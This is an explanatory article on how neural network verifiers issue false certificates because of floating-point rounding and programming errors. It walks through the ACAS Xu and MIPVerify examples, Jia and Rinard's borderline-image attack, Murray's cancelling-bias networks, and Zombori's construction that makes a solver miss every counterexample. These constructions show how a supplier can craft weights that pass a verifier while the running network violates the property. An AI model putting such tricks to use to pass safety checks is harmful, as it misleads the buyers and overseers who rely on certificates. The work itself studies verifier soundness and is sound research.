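# Soundness failures of neural network verifiers from floating-point error and implementation bugs

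## What a verifier proves and how computer arithmetic differs from it

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network satisfies a stated property for every input in some region. A proof would also cover the inputs nobody tested, which is why people want one before they put a network in charge of something dangerous. The oldest benchmark is a set of networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) describes one of its properties, that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and closing.

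A certificate is a verifier's verdict that a network satisfies a given property. The certificate is false if the network violates that property when it runs on a computer. Some false certificates come from rounding, because the mathematics behind most verifiers uses real numbers, while computers round nearly every result. Others come from programming errors.

### Networks, margins and the robustness property

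A feed-forward network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases, and applies an activation function to every entry. Verification researchers usually use the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), so layer i computes V_i = ReLU(W_i · V_(i−1) + B_i). ReLU is attractive because it makes the whole network piecewise linear. Once it is known which neurons are active (positive input) and which are inactive, the remaining computation is linear algebra.

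A classifier's last layer, normally without a ReLU, produces one score per class, and the prediction is the class with the highest score. The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the score of a competing class, so the prediction holds while every margin is positive. The property that researchers verify most often is robustness. Take an input x with predicted class c, and a radius ε. The perturbation ball is the set of all x' within distance ε of x, and the network is robust at x if

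for every x' with ‖x' − x‖ ≤ ε and every class j other than c: score_c(x') − score_j(x') > 0.

For images, the distance is often the largest change in any single pixel, so a radius of 0.1 lets every pixel change by up to a tenth of the brightness scale at once. A counterexample is an x' in the ball that violates the inequality.

For example, suppose a small network has one input x and two hidden neurons, which compute h1 = max(0, x) and h2 = max(0, −x). These neurons come from the running example in *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which introduced one of the first verifiers to handle networks of practical interest. Class A has the constant score 1, and class B has the score h1 + h2. The margin of A over B is 1 − h1 − h2, which equals 1 − |x|.

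At x = 0.2 the neurons give h1 = 0.2 and h2 = 0, so A wins with a margin of 0.8. With a radius of 0.6, x' ranges from −0.4 to 0.8. The margin is smallest at x' = 0.8, where it is 0.2, so the property holds. With a radius of 0.9, x' can reach 1.1, where the margin is −0.1, so 1.1 is a counterexample. We can check this on a graph because there is only one input, but a network with 784 input pixels and a few hundred neurons requires a verifier.

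### Soundness, completeness and two families of verifier

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if it proves every true property, given enough time. Either is trivial to achieve alone. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* that an ordinary search for counterexamples, set to answer "true" whenever it finds none, is complete, provided it runs the network as deployed. Such a search is not sound. Unsoundness is much worse for safety than incompleteness, because an unsound verifier can certify a network that violates the property, while an incomplete one only fails to certify some networks that satisfy it.

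Exact solvers are designed to be both sound and complete. They turn the network and the negation of the property into constraints and check whether any assignment of values satisfies all of them. If none does, no counterexample exists. Reluplex uses satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which combines a search over yes-or-no choices with a procedure for arithmetic. The choices here are the states of the neurons, and n neurons allow 2^n combinations, so the solver tries to avoid checking most of them. Reluplex lets a candidate solution temporarily violate the ReLU equations, repairs them one at a time, and splits into an active and an inactive case only for neurons that keep needing repair. Other exact solvers use mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which is optimisation under linear constraints with some whole-number variables. MIPVerify, presented in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural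 Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017), encodes h = max(0, z), for z between known bounds L < 0 and U > 0, as h ≥ z, h ≥ 0, h ≤ U·a and h ≤ z − L·(1 − a), with a equal to 0 or 1. Setting a = 1 forces h = z, and a = 0 forces h = 0. The encoding is exact, provided L and U are valid bounds. On one classifier of handwritten digits, at radius 0.1, MIPVerify decided every test image, as a complete verifier should. It found a counterexample for 4.38% of the images and returned a certificate for the rest.

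Bound propagation gives up completeness for speed. It computes bounds on the network's values layer by layer. In the example with radius 0.6, x' lies in [−0.4, 0.8], so h1 lies in [0, 0.8] and h2 in [0, 0.4]. Their sum is therefore at most 1.2, and the margin is at least −0.2. Because this lower bound is negative, it does not prove the property, although the property is true. The bound is loose because the calculation allows h1 and h2 to be large at the same time, when one of them is always zero. Better methods propagate linear functions of the input instead of constant bounds, but they also lose precision at most neurons whose state can change within the ball. On small digit classifiers, Tjeng and colleagues found that the largest radius an incomplete method could certify was less than half the true one.

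The standard fix is to split the problem, here by cutting the input range at zero. On [−0.4, 0], h1 is zero and the margin is at least 0.6, and on [0, 0.8], h2 is zero and the margin is at least 0.2. Together, these bounds prove the property. This method is called branch-and-bound. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes how current tools use it to recover completeness by splitting either the input region or the state of a neuron that could be active or inactive. As a result, the families of verifiers are now less distinct, and *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) treats current SMT-based solvers and GPU-based bound-propagation tools as versions of the same search. Exact verification of ReLU networks is still NP-complete, which gives the developers of every tool a reason to make each step fast, and floating-point arithmetic is the obvious way to do that.

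### Floating point

A floating-point number has the form s · 2^e, where s is the significand (the digits, with a sign) and e is the exponent (which sets the position of the binary point). The 32-bit format stores 23 bits of significand and 8 of exponent; the 64-bit format stores 52 and 11. The leading 1 of the significand is not stored, so the effective precision is 24 and 53 bits. PyTorch and TensorFlow, the main machine-learning libraries, use 32 bits by default (Manino, Farias et al., *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, 2025), and specialised chips use as few as 16 or 8.

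A result that falls between two neighbouring floating-point numbers must be rounded to one of them. The usual rule is round to nearest, with a result exactly halfway going to the neighbour whose last significand bit is 0 ("ties to even"). Under this rule, one operation has a relative error of at most u, the unit roundoff: the computed value of a + b is (a + b)(1 + δ) with |δ| ≤ u. For p bits of precision, u = 2^−p, which is 2^−24 in the 32-bit format and 2^−53 in the 64-bit one. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, describes the limits of this model. For products and quotients very close to zero, the absolute error is bounded but the relative error is not. A result beyond the largest number in the format (about 3.4 × 10^38 for 32 bits) overflows to infinity, after which no error formula applies, and subtracting infinity from infinity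 yields the special value "Not a Number". ReLU returns either its argument or zero and so never rounds, which means that all the rounding in a ReLU network happens in the multiplications and additions.

A rounding error of one part in sixteen million is negligible in a single operation, but such errors can matter when large numbers cancel. In 64-bit arithmetic, evaluating 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 from left to right gives 0. Just above 2^53, the representable numbers are 2 apart, so 2^53 + 1 lies halfway between 2^53 and 2^53 + 2. The tie rounds to 2^53, and subtracting 2^53 leaves 0. If the sum is reordered as 2^53 − 2^53 + 1, the first two terms cancel exactly and the result is 1. The first order loses the entire answer even though the relative error of each operation is below the unit roundoff. Floating-point addition is not associative, so (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) can differ, and the result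 of a sum can depend on the order of summation.

The result also depends on the number format. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0, because 2^24 + 1 is rounded to 2^24. In 64-bit arithmetic it gives 1. The lost amount can also be larger than 1. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example 10^20 + 2020 − 10^20, which comes out as 0 in 64-bit arithmetic. Neighbouring numbers near 10^20 are 16,384 apart, so 10^20 + 2020 is rounded back to 10^20.

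A network's matrix multiplications consist of sums like these, some with thousands of terms. The mathematical definition does not specify the order of addition, and different libraries and chips add the terms in different orders.

### Three objects that are easy to confuse

"The network is robust" can therefore be a claim about different objects, and Zombori and colleagues ask which one is being verified. It could be the real-arithmetic network, which is the mathematical function computed without rounding, or the deployed network, which is the function that a given program, number format and machine actually compute. The verifier is also a program, usually one that uses floating point, so its own rounding errors may affect its conclusions about either network. Papers in the field have mostly proved their methods sound for the real-arithmetic network. Szász and colleagues call this theoretical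 soundness, as opposed to practical soundness, which concerns deployment.

A toy network shows that all the gaps matter. It has one hidden neuron with a large bias, h = max(0, x + 2^24). Class A's score is h − 2^24, and class B's score is always 0.5. In exact arithmetic the 2^24 terms cancel, so A's score is x, and A beats B whenever x is above 0.5.

Suppose first that the verifier is perfect and works in exact arithmetic. At input 1.25 with radius 0.5, x' ranges from 0.75 to 1.75 and the margin of A is at least 0.25, so the verifier correctly proves the property. Suppose the network is then run in 32-bit floating point, where numbers just above 2^24 are 2 apart. At the centre, 2^24 + 1.25 rounds to 2^24 + 2, so A's score is 2 and the network correctly predicts A. At x' = 0.75, the sum rounds down to 2^24, so A's score is 0 and the network predicts B. The certificate is therefore false for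 the deployed network, even though the verifier made no mistake.

A bias of 2^24 is contrived, but Manino and colleagues give an example with everyday numbers. Over the real numbers, the activation function SoftSign, x / (|x| + 1), provably never decreases as x grows. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, SoftSign of 15 is 0.9375, while SoftSign of 15.00000286, the third representable number after 15, is about 0.93749994. Adding 1 to the second input gives a number in a range where representable numbers are twice as far apart. The sum falls halfway between two of them and rounds up, so the denominator grows proportionally more than the numerator. Whether errors this small can ever change a prediction depends on how they accumulate through the network and how small the margin is, and a certificate must hold even at the input in the ball with the smallest margin.

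Rounding in the verifier alone can produce a false certificate. Suppose the same toy network is deployed in 64-bit arithmetic, where all the sums in this example are exact, and the verifier runs in 32-bit arithmetic. The network predicts B at input 0.25, and the verifier checks all inputs within a radius of 0.5. At x' = 0.75, A wins by 0.25, both in exact arithmetic and in the deployed network. But a bound-propagation verifier that propagates x' ≤ 0.75 through the hidden neuron in 32 bits gets h ≤ 2^24, computes an upper bound of 0 on A's score, and certifies B with a margin of 0.5. This time the certificate is false for the real-arithmetic network as well. If the verifier had rounded every upper bound up, it would have obtained h ≤ 2^24 + 2 and returned no verdict.

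A verifier can wrongly certify a network even when both use the same floating-point format, because they may perform operations in a different order. Jia and Rinard (2020) observe in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that many verifiers save time by merging a neuron that is always active with the layer after it. In the first case, with input 1.25 and both the verifier and the network running in 32 bits, merging adds the two biases first, 2^24 − 2^24 = 0, so A's score becomes x with no rounding. The verifier issues the certificate, but the deployed network adds x before it subtracts and still predicts B at 0.75. Zombori and colleagues add that for tools built on a commercial MILP solver, the order of operations is hard to find out because it depends on the solver's proprietary heuristics.

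A trained network usually also has to be translated before a verifier can read it. Verifiers read networks in the ONNX exchange format and properties in the VNN-LIB language, and Cordeiro and colleagues criticize both for lacking a formal definition of what their expressions mean. The ONNX documentation described convolution, one of the most common operations in image networks, in a single sentence with no mathematical specification. VNN-LIB can only express whether some input satisfies a condition, so anyone who wants to prove that "for every input the margin is positive" has to negate the property by hand. If they make a mistake, the verifier can produce a correct proof of the wrong statement.

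### Programming errors

None of the above requires a bug, but verifiers also have bugs, and a bug can produce a false certificate even in exact arithmetic. As an invented example, suppose a programmer forgot that multiplying an interval by a negative weight requires swapping its ends. In the two-neuron network, at input −0.5 with radius 0.6, x' lies in [−1.1, 0.1], so −x' lies in [−0.1, 1.1]. Without the swap, the program takes −0.1 as the upper limit for −x', treats h2 as always zero, and reports a margin of at least 0.9, but the true margin at x' = −1.1 is −0.1.

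Published soundness proofs offer little protection, because they concern the algorithm, not its implementation. *FocusBranch* (2026), a method for images in which an attacker may change a limited number of pixels, proves that if the program answers "verified" then the network is robust. The theorem begins "Suppose the MILP solver is sound," so the proof does not cover the solver, which is some of the most intricate code involved.

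### Early signs of trouble

The people who built the first practical verifiers knew about rounding errors. SMT solvers normally compute with exact fractions to guarantee soundness. Katz and colleagues used floating-point arithmetic in Reluplex instead because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower, and a large network can require millions of steps on fractions whose numerators and denominators keep getting longer. As a safeguard, the program measured after every 5,000 steps how far its current values had drifted from the original equations, and it rebuilt its working equations if the total error exceeded 10^−6. Most of their experiments needed two rebuilds or fewer. They wrote that this technique "does not guarantee soundness" and left soundness in floating point as a future goal.

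Reports of numerical errors soon followed. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018), which introduced a competing verifier called ReluVal, mentions that some of Reluplex's counterexamples were spurious because of rounding. Such false alarms are less dangerous than missed counterexamples. In *Verification of Neural Networks* (2020), Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues ran several tools on image classifiers from which they had pruned neurons or weights to make verification easier. On some of the sparsest networks, MIPVerify returned arrays of "Not a Number". Its developers confirmed that the cause was numerical and that Gurobi, the underlying commercial solver, handled the sparse matrices badly.

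The same experiments produced a more worrying result with Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. On some networks it immediately answered that the query was not satisfiable, which in a search for counterexamples certifies that none exist. Guidotti and colleagues suspected numerical instability here too, but had confirmed it only for MIPVerify. They counted all such runs as timeouts, so their results do not show how many of Marabou's instant answers were false, if any.

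Jia and Rinard cite these two papers as evidence that Reluplex and MIPVerify had occasionally given incorrect results. The papers reported only false alarms, something like a crash and some suspicious answers, and neither presented a certificate together with an input that refuted it. Jia and Rinard wrote that nobody had yet tried to exploit floating-point error systematically to break verification results, and they set out to do so.

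## Rounding in the running network

Jia and Rinard looked for pairs of images in which a verifier certifies the first, but the running network gives a different class to the second, which lies in the first image's perturbation ball. They considered two attackers. One can choose the inputs to a fixed, honestly trained network. The other can also choose the weights, as a supplier could if the buyer accepts any network that passes a verifier. Rounding errors in an honestly trained network are tiny, so the first attacker has to find an input where a tiny error changes the class, while the second can choose weights that make the errors large.

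### Finding an input where rounding decides

With fixed weights, the attacker needs an input at which the certificate is true by less than the rounding error. Jia and Rinard prove that such inputs exist for practically every classifier. Let f(x) be the smallest margin of class t over the ball around x, so that the network is robust at x, with prediction t, exactly when f(x) > 0. Then f is positive at an input where the network robustly predicts t, and negative at an input that it assigns to a different class. Along the straight line between two such inputs, f changes continuously, because the network is a continuous function in real arithmetic and the ball moves continuously with its centre. It therefore passes through every value between its two end values, so for any E > 0 there is an input x0 on the line with 0 < f(x0) < E.

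If E is smaller than the rounding error, a correct certificate at x0 is no longer reliable for the running network. This does not by itself give a counterexample, because rounding might raise the margin at the critical point. A counterexample still requires finding an input where rounding lowers the margin below zero.

Jia and Rinard took a certified image and changed its most influential pixel by at most 10^−6 in either direction. No neuron switched between active and inactive, so in exact arithmetic the scores would have changed in proportion to the change in the pixel. In the running network they changed irregularly, sometimes by much more than the pixel did. Trying many tiny changes therefore turns up some that lower the margin. Different implementations of the same network also gave different errors, so Jia and Rinard attacked each one separately.

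Their search has three steps. The first creates the borderline image by dimming a test image. They multiplied every pixel by a factor α between 0 and 1 and used the verifier to check whether the result was robust. The image passed at full brightness (α = 1) and failed at black (α = 0), so they repeatedly halved the interval between these factors until its endpoints were less than 10^−7 apart, with only the larger one certified. Halving alone takes 24 queries, but the solver often became extremely slow near the boundary, and they then switched to dividing the remaining interval into 16 parts.

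The second step finds the near-worst input in the ball around the dimmed image. A verifier normally returns an input only when it finds a counterexample, and it has just certified that this image has none. Jia and Rinard therefore subtracted a small amount τ from the margin, which only requires editing a bias in the last layer. If τ is below the smallest margin in the ball, the verifier still certifies the altered network. If τ is slightly above it, the verifier returns a counterexample to the altered network, and this input has a margin of just under τ in the original network. A second binary search narrowed τ to within 10^−7.

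In the last step, which is random, they ran the actual network on the near-worst input, added random changes of at most 2 × 10^−7 to a small patch of pixels, and kept the changes if the margin fell. For a bright pixel, 2 × 10^−7 is about three times the gap between neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers. They repeated this over the whole image up to 1,000 times, always staying inside the ball, and succeeded if the margin ended below zero.

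### Results for five implementations

Jia and Rinard used the complete verifier MIPVerify on two small networks that they trained, one on MNIST (handwritten digits) and one on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Each network had two convolutional and two fully connected layers, and the training made both robust and easy to verify. MIPVerify could certify 94.63% of the MNIST test images at radius 0.1 and 44.73% of the CIFAR-10 test images at radius 2/255, where the radius is the maximum change to each pixel. Jia and Rinard randomly selected 32 certified images from each dataset.

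They then ran each network with five implementations of convolution available in PyTorch, which gives 32 × 2 × 5 = 320 cases. All five compute the same mathematical function. They found a counterexample in 82 cases:

| Implementation of convolution | MNIST (of 32) | CIFAR-10 (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, PyTorch default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
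| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

The Winograd algorithm uses fewer multiplications by transforming the image and the filter, multiplying the results, and transforming back. It is faster but has larger rounding errors, and it failed in half of its 64 cases.

The attack's failure in the other 238 cases is weak evidence that those certificates were true. Jia and Rinard attribute the failures to step two, where the solver timed out or its arithmetic differed too much from the network's, so the random search started from an input with too large a margin. The attack succeeded in all 35 cases where the starting margin in the running network was below 8.3 × 10^−7. In 18 of those, the margin was already negative, so no random changes were needed. The largest starting margin from which the search succeeded was 3.2 × 10^−4, while the largest overall was 3.7.

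Checking that each pair breaks its certificate is easy. Computing the distance between two images takes one subtraction per pixel and then a maximum, so errors do not accumulate, and Jia and Rinard confirmed the distances in 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. The attack logs and images are public in Jia's *realadv* repository.

The relevance of these pairs to ordinary use is less clear. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, object that the refuted certificates belong to dimmed images, and that the certificates for the original test images still stand. They prefer to leave the image unchanged and adjust the radius until the certificate is borderline. Ordinary image files also store each brightness as one of 256 levels, about 0.004 apart, so they cannot hold a change of 10^−7. An attacker who can only submit such files could not use these pairs directly.

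Such a case would also be very unlikely to occur by accident. If the smallest margins of natural images were spread evenly between 0 and 1 (an invented distribution, to illustrate the scale), one image in a million would fall within 10^−6 of the boundary. Jia and Rinard needed dozens of solver calls to put a single image that close.

MIPVerify's solver, Gurobi, also rounds (in 64-bit arithmetic), and Jia and Rinard tested their images on the running implementations, not in exact arithmetic. The 82 certificates were false for the network that ran, but some may also have been false for the real-arithmetic network, in which case the verifier's rounding was part of the cause.

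### Slack in an incomplete verifier

A complete verifier is vulnerable to this attack because it certifies right up to the boundary. An incomplete verifier usually stops well short of the boundary, and that gap might be larger than the rounding error. Jia and Rinard tested this with CROWN, a bound-propagation verifier. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed versions, although MIPVerify had certified all the dimmed ones. CROWN's bounds were loose by much more than the rounding error, so it could not certify an image with almost no margin.

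That protection disappears if the attacker chooses the weights. Bound propagation loses precision at neurons whose state can change within the ball, so Jia and Rinard built a network with no such neurons, which leaves no slack in the bounds. It takes a 13 × 13 image and has a convolutional layer and two layers of 16 neurons, all with random weights and with biases that keep all their neurons active throughout the ball. These layers feed a single neuron u, whose bias is the largest that keeps u inactive throughout the ball. The input to u is therefore exactly zero at one corner of the ball. The score of the first class is u, and that of the second is the constant 10^−7.

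In real arithmetic, u is always 0, so the second class always wins by 10^−7, and CROWN correctly proves this. In the running network, rounding at that corner can push u above 10^−7, which makes the first class win. Jia and Rinard started their random search at the corner and found counterexamples for all five implementations.

A margin of 10^−7 would make a careful buyer suspicious, but the attacker can easily hide it by multiplying both scores by 10^7 and clipping them to [−2, 2]. The second class then wins by 1 in real arithmetic, which looks like an ordinary margin. The multiplication enlarges the rounding error by the same factor. The factor of 10^7 can be spread over seven layers that each multiply by 10.

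### The Lipschitz check

CROWN failed on a network where its bounds had no slack. Another kind of certifier has slack on nearly every network because it bounds the network's sensitivity everywhere with a single number.

A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the distance between two inputs. Let L_j be such a constant for the margin of the predicted class over class j. Moving the input by at most ε lowers this margin by at most L_j · ε, so the network is robust at x if, for every competing class j,

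margin_j(x) > L_j · ε.

Once the constants are known, the check needs one run of the network and a few comparisons. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the same result as a radius. For Euclidean distance, the prediction cannot change within a radius equal to the gap between the two highest scores divided by (√2 · L), where L is now a constant for the scores as a whole.

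The usual way to bound a network's Lipschitz constant is to multiply the constants of its layers. A weight matrix's constant is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. ReLU never increases a distance, so its constant is 1. The product is a valid bound but often much too large, because it is reached only if every layer stretches the same change as much as it can. Brau and colleagues note that the certificates are therefore useful only if the network is specially trained to keep its constant small and its margins large.

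The two-neuron network from the previous section shows why the bound is loose. Its margin is 1 − |x|, so its true Lipschitz constant is 1. The first layer turns x into the pair (x, −x), which stretches distances by √2, and the margin subtracts both hidden values, which can stretch distances by √2 again. Multiplying the two factors gives a bound of 2. At x = 0.2 the margin is 0.8, so the check passes only for radii below 0.4, although the prediction holds for all radii below 0.8.

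### Does the slack absorb the rounding?

Murray examined this question using a certifier by Tobler and colleagues that computes in exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof. Its certificates are true of the real-arithmetic network, so any counterexample must come from rounding in the running network. This removes the ambiguity in Jia and Rinard's experiment. Murray tested three classifiers with 8 to 12 hidden layers, trained for this kind of certificate on MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, and ran them in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

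Murray first searched for counterexamples to see whether any existed. The search starts from a test image and uses a standard attack to find a nearby input in another class. It then repeatedly halves the line between the two, looking for a point x that the certifier certifies at some radius and a point x' within that radius that the network classifies differently. Finally, it moves x outwards to make the radius as large as possible. Murray stopped after 30 counterexamples per network and rechecked each one in exact arithmetic.

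The radii ranged from about 4 × 10^−8 to 2 × 10^−6. They varied with the number format, as expected if rounding is the cause. In 16-bit arithmetic they were between 4 × 10^−4 and 9 × 10^−3, and in 64-bit arithmetic between 10^−16 and 5 × 10^−15.

The slack fails at small radii because it shrinks with the radius. If ε is tiny, L · ε is tiny too, so it can overestimate the true fall in the margin by only a tiny amount. The rounding error stays about the same size, and close enough to the decision boundary it is larger than every other quantity in the check. A complete verifier has no such slack at any radius, which is why Jia and Rinard could break certificates at the ordinary radius of 0.1.

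A perturbation of 10^−6 matters little in practice, so Murray's second search was closer to real use. It used the certified test images themselves, at the Euclidean radii of 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141 for which Tobler and colleagues had evaluated the networks. It was limited to counterexamples that an ordinary image file can store, with each pixel at one of the 256 levels. Each image got five attempts of 200 steps, which followed the gradient towards another class and rounded each candidate to the nearest permitted levels.

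The search found nothing on any of the three networks. An unsuccessful search proves nothing about a particular image, but there is a good reason for the result. A certificate can be refuted only if the rounding errors at x and x' together exceed the amount by which x passed the check plus the amount by which the check overestimated the fall in the margin. At standard radii, most test images passed easily and the rounding errors were very small. Murray accepts that the certifier is sound "in this practical sense" for these networks, inputs and radii. However, its certificates depend on the rounding errors being small enough, which the certifier does not check.

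### Large biases that cancel

Murray then changed the networks so that this fact was no longer true. The MNIST network had no biases, so Murray added a bias of 10^6 to every neuron in the last hidden layer and gave the output layer a bias that cancels the effect. In real arithmetic the two biases cancel except when the large bias keeps a neuron active that would otherwise have been inactive, which has little effect on the predictions.

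In 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers near 10^6 are 1/16 apart, so each hidden value loses any finer detail. The output layer multiplies and adds these inflated values, which adds rounding errors proportional to their size. The last bias removes the inflated part of the sum but leaves the errors. The toy network with a bias of 2^24 in the previous section failed in the same way. Murray estimates that the change increased the deviation between the running network and the real-arithmetic one by about six orders of magnitude.

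The MNIST network still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000. Murray treated the other two networks similarly, and each lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. The same search, at the same radii, now found counterexamples on all three:

| Network | Radius | Added bias | Refuted certificates, original network | Refuted certificates, changed network |
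|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 10^6 | 0 | 24 (0.25%) |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 3 × 10^6 | 0 | 204 (2.5%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 4 × 10^6 | 0 | 370 (7.9%) |

The percentages are shares of the certified images, and the true numbers may be higher because the search can miss counterexamples. The objections to Jia and Rinard's dimmed images do not apply here, because these are unmodified test images at standard radii and both images in every pair can be stored in an ordinary image file. However, this attacker has to control the weights, and Murray found no such failures on the networks as trained.

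The certifier gives nearly the same answers for the original network and the changed one. Its check uses the margin at x and the Lipschitz constants. The margins hardly change, and the constants depend only on the weight matrices, because adding a fixed number to a neuron does not affect the difference between its values at two inputs. The answers are all correct for the real-arithmetic network.

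Using a larger Lipschitz constant would not help either. A Lipschitz constant limits the change in the output in proportion to the distance between inputs, but rounding can make the output jump by a fixed amount between almost identical inputs. Because there are only finitely many 32-bit inputs, some enormous constant would cover all the jumps, but hardly any useful radius would then pass the check. Murray instead keeps the constant and subtracts a separate bound on the rounding error from the margin.

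### Verifying a slightly larger radius

Jia and Rinard discuss two ways to leave room for error and reject both because neither comes with a guarantee. One is to verify radius 0.1 when robustness is only needed at radius 0.09999. The other is to require every margin to exceed a small threshold instead of zero.

For honestly trained networks the reply is strong, probably stronger than they allow. Their dimmed images stopped passing when the brightness factor fell by another 10^−7, so a verifier run at a slightly larger radius would very likely have rejected them. An attacker could dim the image less, until it barely passed at the larger radius, but the counterexample would then have to lie inside the smaller radius that the user claims. Margins there are normally a little higher, and rounding would have to overcome that difference too. Murray's counterexamples for the original 32-bit networks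 all had radii of about 2 × 10^−6 or less, so an allowance of 10^−4 would probably have excluded them.

The allowance is hard to choose because it has to exceed the effect of rounding in the particular network, and an attacker who controls the weights can make that effect as large as necessary. In the toy network with a bias of 2^24, class A's score is x and class B's is 0.5, so a verifier working in exact arithmetic certifies class A at input 1.25 for a radius of 0.7. A cautious user who claims a radius of only 0.3 would still be wrong, because at x = 1, which is 0.25 away, the 32-bit network rounds A's score down to 0 and predicts B. A threshold on the margin fails in a similar way, because the attacker can multiply the scores and their errors by any factor.

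Jin and colleagues reach the same conclusion for certifiers that compute a radius instead of checking a given one. The computed radius can be too large by an amount that depends on the number of input features and arithmetic operations, so no fixed correction is safe for every network. They report that it is easy to construct a linear classifier that has counterexamples within the computed radius even after 0.1 is subtracted from that radius.

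An allowance for rounding error is safe only if someone has first bounded that error for the particular network and implementation. Jia and Rinard call it "extremely challenging" to find a tight bound that is sound for both the verifier and the running network. For example, a bound for ordinary matrix multiplication may not hold for the Winograd algorithm, so they want verifiers to specify which implementations their results cover.

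For some networks, there is no larger radius to try because the region already contains every valid input. Zombori and colleagues built a network in which a rounding error switches between two very different outputs, and MIPVerify still certified it over such a region.

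## Rounding inside the verifier

On that network, the verifier gives the wrong answer even though the running program gives the right one. Jia and Rinard had to search for inputs where an error of roughly 10^−7 was enough to change the class. Zombori and colleagues made MIPVerify overlook half of a network's inputs by exploiting the arithmetic of the solver it relies on.

### How MIPVerify reaches a verdict

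Anyone can check a counterexample from MIPVerify's solver by running the network, but the user has nothing to check when the solver reports that the constraints have no solution and MIPVerify issues a certificate. A rounding error that hides a counterexample is therefore hard to catch.

The constraints for each ReLU contain lower and upper bounds, L and U, on the neuron's input. MIPVerify computes these bounds in a presolve step. If U ≤ 0, the neuron is always inactive, so MIPVerify replaces it with the constant 0. If L ≥ 0, the neuron is always active, so MIPVerify drops the ReLU. Only the remaining neurons need a 0-or-1 variable, and these variables make the problem hard. Tjeng and colleagues tighten the bounds in stages. They start with interval arithmetic, which is fast but loose. For neurons still undecided, they solve a linear program in which the 0-or-1 variables may take any value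 from 0 to 1. Zombori and colleagues describe a third stage that runs the full MILP for a single neuron and stops early. MIPVerify keeps the tightest bound found so far.

On the digit classifier with the 4.38% result, Tjeng and colleagues needed an average of 3.44 seconds per image to compute the bounds in presolve and 0.08 seconds to solve the final problem. For at least half of the images, the solver did not have to branch.

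Only the interval stage of MIPVerify guards against rounding error. Szász and colleagues report that this stage uses 64-bit numbers and rounds each lower bound down and each upper bound up. The later stages use the solver's ordinary arithmetic. Because MIPVerify keeps the smaller of two upper bounds, a solver bound that is slightly too small replaces the valid bound from interval arithmetic.

According to *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon et al., 2025), virtually all available MILP solvers combine floating-point arithmetic with error tolerances, which are the amounts by which a solution may violate a constraint. If a solver accepts a = 10^−6 as zero, the constraint h ≤ U·a with U = 10^6 lets h reach 1 on a neuron that is supposed to be off. This error admits too many solutions, so it tends to produce false alarms. False certificates come from the opposite error, when rounding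 makes the linear program for a branch of the search appear to have no solution. The solver then drops that branch and loses any counterexample in it.

Such problems persist. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) built test networks whose correct answers they could prove by hand. They ran five leading verifiers on these networks and found several problems with numerical tolerances.

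### A neuron that computes ω − ω + 1

The network of Zombori and colleagues has one input x between 0 and 1 and four main neurons:

- A = max(0, x − 0.5)
- B = max(0, 1 + σ·A), where σ is below −2
- C = max(0, ω·B − ω + 1), where ω is huge, for example 10^17
- D = max(0, 1 − 2·C)

The first class has score C and the second has score D. For x up to 0.5, A is 0 and B is 1, so the input to C is ω − ω + 1 = 1, and the first class wins by 1 to 0. Once x exceeds 0.5, B falls below 1. Multiplying by ω magnifies this drop, so C becomes 0 and the second class wins by 1 to 0. With σ = −3 and ω = 10^17, the change happens within about 3 × 10^−18 of 0.5, which is less than the gap between neighbouring 64-bit floating-point numbers there.

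The running network adds the bias last, so it computes (ω − ω) + 1 = 1, which is correct. Zombori and colleagues assume that the attacker can arrange this, because whoever supplies the network also controls how it runs. The solver may add the 1 earlier. The result in 64-bit arithmetic then depends on the order and on the size of ω:

| Order of the sum | ω = 2^52 | ω = 2^53 | ω = 2^54 |
|---|---|---|---|
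| (ω − ω) + 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (ω + 1) − ω | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1 − ω) + ω | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Above 2^53, the 64-bit floating-point format skips some whole numbers, so adding 1 may have no effect. At 2^53 itself, whether the 1 is lost depends on which of the two large numbers the solver combines it with. At 2^54 the 1 is lost either way, so the attack uses values of at least 2^54.

If the input to C comes out as 0, C appears to be 0 for every x, and the first class appears never to win. An upper bound of 0 is also enough for presolve to replace C with a constant. If the interval stage rounds upper bounds up, it cannot have produced that bound, so the error presumably comes from the solver.

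Zombori and colleagues tested the attack with the commercial solvers Gurobi and CPLEX and the open-source solver GLPK. They drew 500 values of σ between −15 and −2 and combined each with 17 values of ω, from 2^54 to 2^70. For each of the resulting 8,500 networks, they used MIPVerify to check whether x = 0.75 has a counterexample within a radius of 1, which covers the whole input range. Every x up to 0.5 is a counterexample, but MIPVerify reported none for any network with any of the three solvers.

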